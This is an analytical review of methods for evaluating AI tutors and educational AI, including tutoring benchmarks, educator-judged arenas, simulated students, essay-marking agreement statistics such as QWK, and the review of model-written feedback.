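Suppose a student writes 3/4 + 1/2 = 4/6. The student has added the top numbers and the bottom numbers separately. The correct answer is 5/4. Here are three possible replies:

- Reply A: "Not quite. You added the bottoms, but fourths and halves are pieces of different sizes. 1/2 is 2/4, so the answer is 3/4 + 2/4 = 5/4. Now try 2/3 + 1/6."
- Reply B: "Good try! You added the bottoms, but fourths and halves are pieces of different sizes. How many fourths make a half?"
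- Reply C: "Thanks for showing your work! Is 4/6 bigger or smaller than the 3/4 you started with? Does that seem right?"

Reply C works because 4/6 is about 0.67 and 3/4 is 0.75, so the student has added something and ended up with less.

On MRBench's dimensions, reply B would probably earn all eight desired labels. Reply A would earn six, because it reveals the answer and its tone is neutral. Reply C would also earn six, because it only hints at a mistake without saying where it is. MathTutorBench's reward model would probably rank B first too, and C above A because it learned to score questions above solutions.

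Under TutorBench, the ranking of the replies depends on the task. For a hint, an expert might write this rubric: names the error (+5), explains why fourths and halves can't simply be added (+5), gives the student something to do (+1), encourages the student (+1), states the answer (−5). The positive weights add up to 12, so reply B scores 12/12 (100%), A scores 6/12 (50%) and C scores 2/12 (17%). If the student had instead asked for a full explanation, the expert might give +5 for reaching 5/4 instead of −5. The positive weights would then add up to 17, and A would move ahead of B, with A scoring 94%, B 71% and C 12%.

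KMP-Bench would probably favour A if the prompt called for modelling and one of the other two if it called for questioning. Under TutorMoments, the student's history decides. If the student has been struggling with fractions all session, B passes because it scaffolds without doing the work. A probably fails for over-scaffolding, and C fails because it challenges a student who needs support. If the student has just added five pairs of fractions correctly and this is a slip, C passes, and B fails because it explains something the student already knows. (TutorMoments would really score all three of the tutor's messages, so one reply would not settle the result.)

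Only a test with real students could show which reply is best, and the result might differ between a student who has never understood common denominators and one who was in a hurry.

### Is "never give the answer" a sound rule?

Several of these schemes penalise a tutor for revealing the answer. *The Effortless Trap* (2026), an essay on AI in teaching, offers a good argument for this. It says that students learn only when they do the effortful part themselves, and that a chatbot that does it for them makes them feel they are learning. But the essay relies on the Turkish trial, which can't separate the effect of withholding answers from the effect of giving the chatbot correct solutions.

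*Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) summarises research on human tutoring, which suggests that the timing of an explanation matters more than whether a tutor ever gives one. Students tend to learn at an impasse, when the methods they know can't produce the next step, and a tutor's explanation works best after they reach one. Confusion can help if the student resolves it, but does harm if it turns into frustration or boredom. Letting students struggle before teaching them can deepen their understanding, depending on how the tutor supports the struggle. Researchers call the problem of how much help to give the "assistance dilemma".

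For the student who wrote 4/6, this favours B or C as a first reply. If the student then answers "idk" to two more hints, A may be the better choice, especially because it ends with a new problem to try. A tutor that followed the rule strictly would have to offer a fourth hint.

The rule against revealing the answer is also a weak measure of teaching when a benchmark relies on it. A tutor that always replied "try again" would never break it, and MRBench's novices did well on it while giving almost no useful guidance. Maurya and colleagues justify withholding the answer because most of their conversations are short and stop at an early mistake. That is a reasonable default for such conversations, and they also score guidance and actionability, which "try again" would fail. But if developers train a tutor to maximise scores that reward withholding the answer, it may learn to do so even with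 students who have been stuck for ten minutes.

A better rule would depend on how many attempts the student has made and what help they have already had. TutorMoments partly allows for this, because teachers could see the conversation when they judged each moment. But the teachers' judgements could also be wrong. In *Investigating Language in Tutoring Sessions*, a presentation on maths tutoring, Bernado, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) say there is mostly no evidence on how effective particular tutoring moves are. Three of the five researchers also worked on TutorMoments.

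An experiment could test whether benchmarks should penalise every reply that contains the answer. Researchers could randomly assign students to three versions of the same tutor, which give the worked answer after the first mistake, after the third, or never, and test the students without the tutor a week later. If students whose tutor never gave the answer did no better than those whose tutor waited for three mistakes, benchmark designers would have no reason to penalise every such reply.

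## How are whole tutoring conversations tested?

If the student who wrote 4/6 gets a sensible hint and replies "ok", the tutor has to find out whether the student has understood or just wants to be left alone. Later, the tutor has to judge when to move on to the next problem. A benchmark that scores one reply to a fixed conversation can't test these skills.

It can't test memory either. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that keep information between sessions, describes what goes wrong when tutoring lasts for weeks. Students forget, so a tutor that never revises its record of mastered skills will skip practice that the student needs. A tutor that marks a misconception as corrected without checking may leave the student still holding it.

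Testing a whole tutoring conversation requires a person or another language model to play the student. The student's messages depend on what the tutor says, so each tutor faces a different conversation. Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on chatbots' answers, avoids this by sending two models the same message at every turn, but then neither model can guide a lesson. Tutoring evaluations instead let each model run its own conversation.

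### Educators in the role of students

*Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* describes a test that Google's LearnLM team ran in May 2025. It compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and two versions of GPT-4o, one of which (ChatGPT-4o) ran in the ChatGPT app.

The team prepared 49 scenarios with input from teachers, education organisations and Gemini product staff. Each gave a subject, a learning goal, an opening message, a description of the student and a list of things to do during the conversation. The students were played by 189 educators and teaching specialists, who drew on their experience of real ones. They talked to two models in turn, without knowing which, and chose the conversation that better helped them reach the goal. This produced 2,666 conversations in 1,333 pairs, about 14 conversations per person.

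Someone playing a student is badly placed to judge the teaching, so the team asked a pool of 206 educators and experts to read the transcripts, again without the models' names. About three of them assessed each pair of conversations. They rated each conversation on 25 statements, using a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and then chose the better tutor. The statements come from the team's earlier work on LearnLM and cover five principles.

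| Principle | Statements | Examples of what the tutor should do |
|---|---|---|
| Manages cognitive load | 9 | Explain things in a logical order; avoid contradicting itself |
| Inspires active learning | 4 | Ask questions that make the student think; avoid giving answers too quickly |
| Deepens metacognition (students' awareness of their own thinking) | 4 | Guide students to find their own mistakes; explain the plan |
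| Stimulates curiosity | 3 | Respond well when the student becomes frustrated |
| Adapts to the learner | 5 | Change approach when the student is stuck; avoid withholding information unproductively |

Several of these statements can be judged only over a whole conversation, since a single reply can't show a change of approach. Tutors lose points under the rubric both for holding back too much and for giving answers away, so a tutor that answered every request with another question would not score well. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on all five principles, with 82% to 84% of the maximum on each.

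### From votes to a ranking

The team turned the experts' choices into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, a method for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It gives each competitor a strength s and assumes that

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

A program then finds the strengths that make the observed results most likely. Suppose Tutor A beats Tutor B in 60 of 100 comparisons, and B beats Tutor C in 60 of 100. Strengths of 9 for A, 6 for B and 4 for C fit both results, since 9/15 and 6/10 are both 0.6. Given these strengths, A should beat C in 9/13, or 69%, of comparisons, although nobody has compared the two. Elo ratings, which come from chess, put the same strengths on a logarithmic scale, with A about 70 points above B.

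If someone then compared A and C 100 times and each won 50, no set of strengths could fit all three results. The best fit would give A only a 53% chance of beating B, although A won 60% of those comparisons. This can easily happen with tutors, because one may be better with essays and another with equations, but the model gives each tutor a single strength.

Excluding ties, experts judged Gemini 2.5 Pro the better tutor in 61.0% of comparisons with ChatGPT-4o, 71.3% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 74.2% with o3 and 81.8% with GPT-4o.

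The order of the other four models rests on indirect evidence, because Gemini apparently took part in every comparison. The team reports an average of 6.8 role-players for each match-up in each scenario, and 6.8 role-players × 49 scenarios × 4 match-ups comes to about 1,333, the total number of pairs. On these figures, ChatGPT-4o would beat Claude about 61% of the time, but that estimate comes only from how each did against Gemini.

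### What the experts' preferences can show

When the educators who had played students judged their own conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o tied for first, but experts who read the same conversations preferred Gemini. One educator wrote of ChatGPT-4o, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it," but added that it was no good as a tutor.

Google's team explains the gap by arguing that what students find immediately helpful often isn't good teaching. This is plausible, since students in the Turkish trial also misjudged how much they had learned. But the results would look the same if the readers were rewarding the appearance of good teaching, such as frequent guiding questions, even though these had helped the person in the conversation no more than ChatGPT-4o's explanations. Only a test of learning could show which account is right, and the arena had none because the educators already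 knew the material.

People who know the material can still play some kinds of student convincingly. Many in the arena tried to change the subject or get the tutor to do the homework, and commented on which tutors gave in. Confusion is harder to act out, because an adult who understands fractions has to guess when a child's misconception would give way, and will not have forgotten the lesson a week later. The arena is therefore better evidence of how a tutor handles a reluctant student than of how it handles a confused one.

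Google was also testing its own model with scenarios, instructions and a rubric it had written. It had recently built LearnLM's teaching abilities into Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the rubric also came from the LearnLM project, so Gemini may have been trained in the qualities the experts were looking for. Hiding the models' names prevents judges from favouring a brand but can't correct for this possible advantage.

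*ELMES+* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides some outside support for the ranking. In that study, 11 experts scored four models without knowing which was which. On guided tutoring, Gemini 2.5 Pro received 3.93 out of 5 and GPT-4o received 3.45. InnoSpark, the education model that did poorly on ELBench, scored higher than both, at 4.03, but Google's arena did not include it.

The design is expensive, as Google acknowledges, and each new model needs new conversations. All five models are now out of date, so the 2025 ranking doesn't show which model a school should choose today. The ranking is also based on single sessions, while students learn over weeks or months.

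### Simulated students

A language model can play the student at a small fraction of the cost, and it can sit the same test before and after a lesson. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *TeachBench*, used this to measure teaching by its results. They took 1,089 questions in seven subjects from the Gaokao, China's university-entrance exam, and proceeded in five steps:

1. Gemini 3 turned the exam syllabus into a tree of knowledge points, GPT-5 filled in gaps, and people checked the result.
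2. A language model labelled each question with the knowledge points it requires.
3. The simulated student, a small model named Qwen2.5-7B, answered the questions without a lesson.
4. The tutor taught the student the relevant knowledge points, without seeing the question, until it announced that it had finished or the conversation reached 30 turns.
5. The student answered the question again, with the transcript of the lesson in front of it.

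Hiding the question prevents a tutor from just teaching the answer. Each tutor taught three sessions, and the student answered 64 times after each one, so a lucky guess would have little effect. The table shows some of the results on the 166 maths questions.

| What the student received | Score (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.53 | |
| A list of the knowledge points | 64.90 | 4.37 |
| A lesson from a copy of itself | 66.54 | 6.01 |
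| A lesson from GPT-5 | 67.63 | 7.10 |
| A lesson from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.13 | 7.60 |
| A lesson from Qwen3-235B | 68.16 | 7.63 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the test can tell good tutors from weaker ones, but their results only weakly support this. The list of topics alone produced 57% of the largest gain, and a lesson from a copy of the student produced 79%. All the tutors finished within 1.6 percentage points of each other, or fewer than three questions on a 166-question test.

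In four of the other six subjects, the student model scored lower after the lessons. Its chemistry score fell from 72.15% to 66.46% after lessons from GPT-5, and its physics score from 71.93% to 68.85%. Biology and geography also fell, while history and politics rose by three to five points. Li and colleagues suggest that physics and chemistry problems require students to apply knowledge to complicated situations, which is harder to teach. But the list of knowledge points alone lowered the chemistry score by 5.16 points, before any teaching. Being told the topic doesn't make real students worse at chemistry, so the extra text probably interfered with the student model's answers.

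Giving the tutors example problems to teach with also reduced the gains, from 7.10 points to 4.06 for GPT-5 and from 7.60 to 3.33 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the transcripts, tutors with examples spent the lesson correcting particular mistakes and neglected the general idea. Human tutors sometimes do this too, so this may be a weakness in their teaching. But without human students for comparison, it is impossible to tell how much of the drop comes from the teaching and how much from the way a small model reads a long transcript.

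The second test is also open-book. The student can see the whole lesson when it answers, so a tutor gains nothing by helping it remember.

*PEBBLE* scores what the tutor does at each turn, so it doesn't depend on the simulated student learning anything. It tested eight models in 240 short simulated conversations each, across four areas of STEM. An LLM judge scored the tutors on five qualities: scaffolding, asking diagnostic questions, repairing misconceptions, encouraging students to reflect on their thinking, and emotional support. The scoring formula subtracts points for helping too much. To reduce contamination, a program generates the items from templates, and some tests use reworded versions.

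The models scored close to the maximum on emotional support and reflection but did poorly on diagnosing and repairing misconceptions. Scores near the maximum can't distinguish one tutor from another, so the ranking depends mostly on diagnosis and repair, the skills for which simulated students are least reliable. If the student model doesn't consistently show its assigned misconception, a good tutor may get no credit for diagnosing or repairing it.

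### A month of lessons

EduClaw-Bench extends simulated tutoring to 30 days. Its learners are based on real knowledge-tracing data, meaning records of students' right and wrong answers from which a program estimates which skills each student has mastered. Suppose the program starts with a 40% chance that a student can add fractions with different denominators. It assumes that students who can do this still slip 10% of the time, and that those who can't will guess correctly 20% of the time. After one correct answer the estimate becomes

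(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.75

The program updates the estimate after each further answer. Some systems also lower it over time to allow for forgetting. Edtech Insiders reports that almost no combination of model and agent software in EduClaw-Bench, including some with GPT-5.5, kept up strong tutoring for the whole period. A tutor has to remember what the student can do, space out practice and keep to a strategy.

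Real student records are a better basis for a simulated learner than a prompt that tells a model to act like a child. But knowledge tracing, which uses such records, predicts only whether a student will answer correctly. It doesn't predict how the student would explain a mistake or react to a third hint, so the simulated learner's dialogue needs another source.

*RegulaTutor* (2026) tests a tutoring system on LongTutor, a benchmark that examines memory without simulating a student's replies. Each of its 1,000 cases combines 199 records of a learner's past work with a new question. The tutor has to find the relevant evidence, choose one of four diagnoses and write a teaching response, which is scored from 1 to 5 on qualities such as how well it uses the learner's history. The test can detect a tutor that ignores a student's past work, but it can't show how the student would respond.

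### Do simulated students perform like real ones?

In *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) compared 11 models with American schoolchildren. They gave the models 249 maths and 240 reading questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a test that the US government gives to samples of students in grades 4, 8 and 12. All the questions were multiple-choice and had no diagrams. The published NAEP results show what percentage of students chose each option.

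They placed models and students on one scale with the Rasch model, which keeps only the ability θ and the difficulty (here b) from the formula that *K-12EduBench* uses:

P(correct) = exp(θ − b) / (1 + exp(θ − b))

The average student has an ability of 0. A question that 70% of students answer correctly has a difficulty of about log(0.3/0.7), or −0.85, so a model with an ability of 1 would get it right 86% of the time. If abilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, that model is at the 84th percentile. A model that imitates the average student well should be at about the 50th.

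Each model first answered normally and then with instructions to behave like an average student in the grade. The table gives some of the percentiles, with the normal result first.

| Model | Maths, grade 4 | Maths, grade 12 | Reading, grade 4 | Reading, grade 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 98.9 → 98.3 | 95.1 → 99.3 | 99.3 → 99.9 | 86.7 → 86.8 |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 99.8 → 75.3 | 98.9 → 98.4 | 99.9 → 24.5 | 65.1 → 58.7 |
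| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6 → 18.5 | 96.1 → 30.3 | 98.2 → 5.2 | 77.9 → 30.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 89.0 → 44.7 | 79.5 → 45.5 | 99.7 → 61.8 | 68.3 → 43.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.7 → 58.9 | 63.7 → 57.8 | 94.3 → 67.9 | 83.9 → 55.5 |

The strongest model, o3-mini, could hardly play an average student. When instructed to do so, Qwen2.5-7B went from near the top to near the bottom. GPT-3.5 Turbo came close to the average in several columns but fell to the 12th percentile in grade 8 maths. Mistral-7B matched the average fairly well in maths even without instructions, because it was weak in the subject. Across all models, the instructions reduced the average distance from the 50th percentile in grade 4 maths only from 40.5 points to 27.5. Models trained for teaching did no better than the others.

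TeachBench uses the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, as its student. When answering normally, the model outperformed about 96% of American twelfth-graders on these maths questions, so TeachBench may be measuring how well a lesson brings out knowledge the model already has.

Srivatsa and colleagues recommend three checks before anyone uses a model in place of students. Its ability should fall within the normal range for the grade, rise from one grade to the next, and not vary widely when the prompt changes. They call these checks necessary but not sufficient. A model could pass all three and still miss different questions than students do. Ekaterina Kochmar, a co-author, told Sparks (2025), in *How AI Simulations Match Up to Real Students*, that simulated students "fail in different ways than humans". For example, a child may misunderstand the order of operations and make that error consistently,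 while a model has to be told to do so.

*Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) tested whether questions that are hard for people are also hard for models. It compared the probability a model assigned to the correct answer with the share of people who answered correctly. The highest correlations, on one set of English reading questions, ranged from 0.32 to 0.56 depending on the model. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and on some fourth-grade history questions the correlation was negative.

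### Simulated students in conversation

In tutoring, a student's messages matter as well as their test answers. Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, used about 1,900 online conversations between middle-school students and trained human tutors on Eedi. They gave a model the conversation up to a certain point, had it write the student's next message, and compared it with the real student's message.

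When Scarlatos and colleagues simply told GPT-4.1 to behave like a student, its message was the same kind as the real student's, such as an answer or a request for information, only 50% of the time. When the real student had made a mistake, GPT-4.1 made the same one 2% of the time, and GPT-5 mini, which could reason before replying, did so 1% of the time. Even with a summary of how the student behaved in that conversation, GPT-4.1 reproduced only 19% of the mistakes.

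The models' writing style also distinguished them from real students. Real students averaged about four words per message, while GPT-4.1 averaged nearly 11 even after seeing an example conversation. When a tutor asked whether a student was happy to enter an answer, the real student typed "yes", while GPT-5 mini wrote "Yes, thanks — I'll enter D."

A perfect match is impossible because the same child might reply differently on another day, and nobody knows how high these scores could go. But the failure to make the right mistakes matters a lot for evaluation, because much of a tutor's work is finding out what a student has misunderstood.

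### Why a model that knows the answer makes a poor learner

Suppose a model playing a student is instructed to add the tops and bottoms of fractions separately. It writes 3/4 + 1/2 = 4/6, and the tutor replies, "Are you sure?" The model can already add fractions correctly, so it can switch to 5/4 at once, and the benchmark records a learning gain as if the question had taught it the method. A real ten-year-old might say yes, change the answer to 4/8, or stop replying, even though the tutor's question was equally good.

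*AdaTutor* (2026) reports that simulated students tend to revert to the underlying model's abilities instead of keeping their assigned knowledge gaps. Models have trouble playing a struggling student because developers train them to be correct and helpful. According to *TutorCaseBench*, simulated students rarely show frustration, stay unnaturally attentive and accept feedback without resistance. Such students would make almost any tutor look effective, including one that explains too much or never checks for understanding.

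Adak and colleagues warn that a faulty simulator does more damage when developers use it for training as well as testing. If a tutor learns to handle the simulator's artificial mistakes and is then tested on the same simulator, its score will rise without any improvement for real students. *StudentSim* (2026) describes training a tutor with a reward based partly on how many problems a simulated student solves after the conversation. If the simulated student solves a problem because the model stopped imitating a student's difficulties, the training reinforces whatever the tutor said just before.

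### Attempts to build better simulated students

One remedy is to keep track of what the simulated student is supposed to know. In AdaTutor's tests, each student has a profile of four skills affected by gaps, misconceptions or a mixture of the two. Separate checks examine whether the student's replies fit the profile, whether the answer in its message matches the one it submits for scoring, and whether something the tutor said justifies a change in what the student knows. The last check would reject the sudden jump to 5/4 after "Are you sure?". Someone still has to decide how much explanation justifies a change, and that amount varies among real children.

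Training a model on real conversations works better than giving it instructions alone. Scarlatos and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model far smaller than GPT-4.1, on 1,147 of the Eedi conversations, then refined it using their measures of realism. Its messages were of the right kind 68% of the time, and their wording was closer to that of real students. But it reproduced the student's mistake only 5% of the time, and its messages averaged just over two words, shorter than the real ones. It also simulated all students the same way, although some real students wrote a lot and others seemed helpless throughout. StudentSim also trains its simulators on records of real students' behaviour.

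TutorCaseBench makes simulated students more difficult, since they are otherwise unnaturally cooperative, by basing its 923 conversations on published case studies of students with challenging behaviour. The case studies describe both what the student did and which response was appropriate, but a language model still has to fill in what the student says between the documented events. The 11 LLM tutors tested had trouble giving support that fitted the case, especially over the long term.

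Tests on simulated learners can miss problems that real students notice, as happened with the *Learning Engagement Assistant (LEA)* (2026), a tutoring system for university courses. Its developers first tested it on simulated learners with six profiles, which differed in prior knowledge, motivation and other traits, and its performance stayed stable over a simulated term. But the formulas that generated the learners' motivation and mental load came from the same family that the tutor used to estimate them, so the test could hardly reveal errors in those formulas. Students in a real class later complained that the system was rigid and that they grew tired of its constant praise.

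*EvalConvoLearn* (Moreau-Pernet, 2026) provides an open-source tool for checking whether simulated learners behave like real ones. Benchmark builders now often report how well an LLM judge agrees with people. If they also reported how closely their simulated learners match real ones, readers could see how far to trust gains measured with simulated learners.

### What simulation is still good for

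A simulated student can expose faults in a tutor that don't depend on how people learn. In TeachBench, some tutors never announced that the lesson was over and kept exchanging acknowledgements with the student, so Li and colleagues set a limit of 30 turns. Developers can also run hundreds of conversations overnight to check whether a new version contradicts itself, forgets what the student said ten messages earlier, or gives away the answer when a student keeps asking. Failing these tests is informative even if the simulated student is crude, but passing them is much weaker evidence.

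Scarlatos and colleagues suggest that human tutors could practise on simulated students, because a poor explanation would harm nobody. They warn that simulations may represent some groups of children badly, and recommend testing any AI tool with real students before schools adopt it widely.

Test designers also use simulated students to estimate how hard a question is before any real student sees it. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) tests this by comparing simulated students with national results on 631 NAEP maths questions. Srivatsa and colleagues cite a study in which answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave statistics for each question similar to those from a trial with 50 students. Estimating difficulty is easier than replacing a learner, because the simulation only has to be right about a whole group and designers can check its estimates as soon as real students sit the test.

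Nobody yet knows whether tests with simulated students rank tutors in the right order, which would matter more to a school than whether the simulated students' messages look realistic. *StudentBench* (2026) measured how much real people learned from 13 AI tutors, so researchers could test the same tutors with simulated students and compare the two rankings. With 13 tutors, the comparison would be conclusive only if the rankings clearly agreed or clearly differed.

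## How are feedback, marking and generated teaching material evaluated?

Language models also mark essays, comment on drafts, and write reading passages and worksheets. This work is easier to evaluate than tutoring in one respect, because it produces a finished text rather than a conversation, but it can be hard to find something to compare that text with. An evaluator can compare a model's mark for an essay with a teacher's. There is no similar reference for a comment on the essay, since two good teachers may write quite different comments. Software can check some properties of a worksheet, such as its reading level, but not whether a lesson that uses it will go well.

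### Marking

According to Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena, in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, most researchers judge automatic essay marking by how well it agrees with human marks. The usual measure is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). Cohen's kappa treats all disagreements alike, so giving a 4 to an essay that deserves a 5 counts as much as giving it a 1. QWK squares the size of each disagreement, so large errors count for much more:

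QWK = 1 − (average squared difference between the two markers) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

The chance figure is what we would get by pairing the two markers' marks at random. Suppose a teacher and three programs each mark the same ten essays on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Marker | Marks for the ten essays | Exact matches | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1 1 2 2 3 3 4 4 5 5 | | |
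| Program A | 1 2 2 3 3 3 3 4 4 5 | 6 | 0.875 |
| Program B | 1 3 2 4 3 3 2 4 3 5 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Program C | 3 3 3 3 3 3 3 3 3 3 | 2 | 0 |

Programs A and B both match the teacher on six essays and have the same chance figure (3.2). But A's four errors are one mark each, for an average squared difference of 0.4, while B's are two marks each, for an average of 1.6. Program C is never more than two marks out, yet its QWK is zero because its marks do not distinguish better essays from worse ones.

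QWK also depends on how widely the marks are spread. If the teacher had given five 3s and five 4s, a program that marked two of the 3s as 4s and two of the 4s as 3s would have a QWK of only 0.2, even though its errors were the same in number and size as Program A's. QWK scores from two schools are therefore hard to compare.

Both benchmarks on The Learning Agency's leaderboard use human judgement as the standard. In ASAP 2.0, a model has to score persuasive essays by students. In the Eedi Misconception Annotation Project, it has to name the misconception behind a student's mistake, such as writing 3/4 + 1/2 = 4/6. The leaderboard also compares what the models cost to run, since the most accurate one may be too expensive for a school.

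The Learning Agency cites constructive feedback as something general benchmarks miss. But a dataset can join the leaderboard only if experts have labelled it and a computer can apply the scoring criteria. Marking and diagnosis meet these conditions easily, but feedback doesn't, which may be why the first two benchmarks leave it out.

### How well do models mark university essays?

OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a 2026 report from a project led by the University of Cambridge, describes a test of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on 761 psychology essays. The essays came from 125 students at three British universities, who wrote them for 87 assignments between 2022 and 2025. Examiners had already marked them out of 100 in the normal way.

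The researchers tried 27 prompts with each model. The prompts differed in how much of the marking rubric they included, whether they described the usual spread of marks, and how they told the model to reach its mark. The researchers chose the best prompt for each model on a sample of 153 essays, then combined the three models' marks, giving more weight to the models that had been more accurate on that sample. The table shows how well the combined marks agreed with the examiners' marks. The results include the 153 essays, so they are probably slightly too favourable.

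| University | Essays | Same degree class | Average difference in marks | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 |

British degree classes are mostly ten marks wide, with an upper second (2:1) starting at 60 and a First at 70. An average difference of 5.2 marks is therefore about half a degree class.

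According to the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, the researchers suspect that the gap between universities comes from differences in the range of marks, which was narrowest at Cambridge and widest at Manchester Metropolitan. This could explain the agreement on degree class, because a program that gives every essay a 2:1 will often be right where most essays deserve one. It doesn't explain QWK, because the wider range of marks at Manchester Metropolitan should have raised it. The type of essay may also matter, since all the Cambridge essays came from supervised exams and all the Manchester Metropolitan ones were coursework, which students have time to polish.

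The models gave higher marks to essays that were longer or had more complex sentences and a wider vocabulary, although these features had almost no relationship with the examiners' marks. A student writing in a second language might lose marks as a result, and an average agreement score wouldn't reveal it. Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, treats fairness, transparency and accountability as requirements alongside validity in *Principles of AI use in marking*.

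The models were also least accurate on the best and worst essays. On average, every model gave essays that an examiner had marked at 75 several marks fewer, and essays marked at 50 several more. Telling the models about this tendency in the prompt did not remove it.

Some of this gap would appear even with a perfect marker, because examiners make errors too. Suppose the average mark is 62 and two examiners' marks correlate at 0.6. Essays that the first examiner marked at 75 include some that were marked too high, so a second examiner would give them an average of 62 + 0.6 × 13, or about 70. By the same reasoning, essays marked at 50 would average about 55 from the second examiner. The gap that OpRaise found is therefore weak evidence of bias on its own.

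The spread of the models' marks is stronger evidence. If examiners' marks have a reliability of 0.6, a perfect marker's marks would have about 77% of their spread (the square root of 0.6). Claude's marks at Nottingham had 82% of the examiners' spread, which is not concerning, but Gemini's at Cambridge had only 47%. Having a second examiner mark the same essays blind would show how much of the problem comes from the models. OpRaise instead compared its results with the agreement usually expected between human markers, and only Cambridge's QWK came close.

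The models were much more consistent than accurate. When the researchers had them re-mark 100 of the essays over five days, Gemini gave the same mark 99% of the time, Claude 98% and GPT-5.4 84%. The models also agreed better with each other (QWK above 0.74 for every pair) than with the examiners. Their shared bias towards long essays and middling marks could produce this agreement, and it is also why averaging the three models' marks did not correct the problem. A university that checked one model's marks against another's would therefore be falsely reassured about their accuracy.

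OpRaise recommends that universities test any system on their own essays and leave the final mark to a person. It suggests using a model as a second reader, with someone looking at the essay again if the model's mark differs greatly from the examiner's. The models in the study date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may mark better.

Marking maths seems to be easier than marking essays. Claude Opus 5.5 led Vals AI's *SAGE* (2026), a benchmark of marking handwritten maths work, with 91.3% accuracy in November 2026. Claude Haiku 5.5 reached 89.8%, and running the whole test cost $3.93 with Haiku and $69.08 with Opus. Accuracy on maths can't be compared directly with agreement on a degree class, but a mark scheme for algebra leaves much less room for disagreement than one for a psychology essay.

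### What agreement means when human markers differ

Errors in human marks limit how closely any marker can agree with them. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) uses classical test theory to estimate the highest QWK that a program could reach on a given set of essays. For one essay question from the original ASAP dataset, the benchmark-tracking site Wizwand lists a QWK of 0.721 between two human markers, a ceiling of 0.915 for a perfect program, and a ceiling of 0.777 for a program that makes as many errors as a human marker (*Automated Essay Scoring on ASAP Prompt 1 All essays (cross-validation)*).

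Both ceilings match what test theory predicts if the official score combines two markers. The reliability of a combined score is

2r / (1 + r)

where r is the agreement between the two markers. With r = 0.721 this gives 0.838. A perfect program's agreement with the combined score is the square root of that, or 0.915. One more human marker would agree with it at √(0.721 × 0.838), or 0.777.

The best program, NPCR, reached 0.856, so on this question a program agrees with the official score better than another human marker would. Comparing its 0.856 directly with the 0.721 between the two humans would exaggerate its lead, because the program is measured against a combined mark that contains less error than either marker's alone.

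This success is compatible with the OpRaise results because NPCR learned from essays already marked on the same question. OpRaise has an average of fewer than nine essays per assignment, too few to train a program on each question, so a university would have to rely on a general model and a rubric.

Matching or exceeding the agreement between human markers also doesn't prove that a program recognises good writing. If both human markers tend to reward long essays, a program that counts words will agree with them, and the marks will look reliable. Students who learn what the program rewards could write longer essays without writing better ones. Checking for this requires evidence other than agreement between marks, such as whether the program's score falls when someone pads an essay with repetition.

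### Feedback by rubric

Feedback is meant to help students improve on the performance that a mark records. Qian, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DeanLLM*, built a system in which a second model, the "dean", checks each of the first model's comments before a student sees it and can ask for a new one.

The review covers sixteen criteria:

- Six rate the content from 0 to 2. They cover alignment with the goals of the task, specificity, encouraging tone, strengths, weaknesses, and clarity.
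- Seven record whether certain kinds of feedback are present, such as advice on next steps, on the method the student used, or on how students can monitor their own work.
- Three record false statements, meaning those that misread the assignment or the student's work, contradict another part of the comment, or conflict with known facts.

To test the dean, three researchers with experience of AI feedback labelled 200 comments that eight models had written on computer science assignments. The assignments were model-generated imitations of real coursework, used to protect students' privacy. The table shows agreement with the researchers' labels as Cohen's kappa. The human figures come from 16 comments that all three researchers labelled.

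| Reviewer | Content | Kinds of feedback | False statements | All labels together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with instructions | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| o3-pro with instructions and examples | −0.02 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4.1 trained on 100 labelled comments | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| Average human coder | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.66 |

On the three groups taken separately, the trained reviewer is about as good as a human at recognising kinds of feedback but much worse at judging content and at catching false statements. Qian and colleagues emphasise the last column, in which it does better than the humans, but that column is misleading because it pools all the labels. Most comments get a high label for content and a "no" for false statements, so a reviewer that knew only the usual label for each criterion would agree with people far more often than chance on the pooled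 labels. This is why the trained reviewer's overall kappa (0.69) is higher than its kappa on any of the three groups.

Another result shows how little the content labels distinguish one comment from another. Qian and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on 45 comments for which the researchers had explained their labels. This version matched 67.5% of the content labels, more than any reviewer given only instructions or examples. But its kappa was exactly zero, and its macro-F1 of 0.269 is what a reviewer would get by giving every comment the same label.

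The researchers' labels may also favour o3-pro, because the researchers could consult the opinions of o3 and o3-pro when they looked for false statements. Some of o3-pro's agreement with these labels may therefore come from its influence on them.

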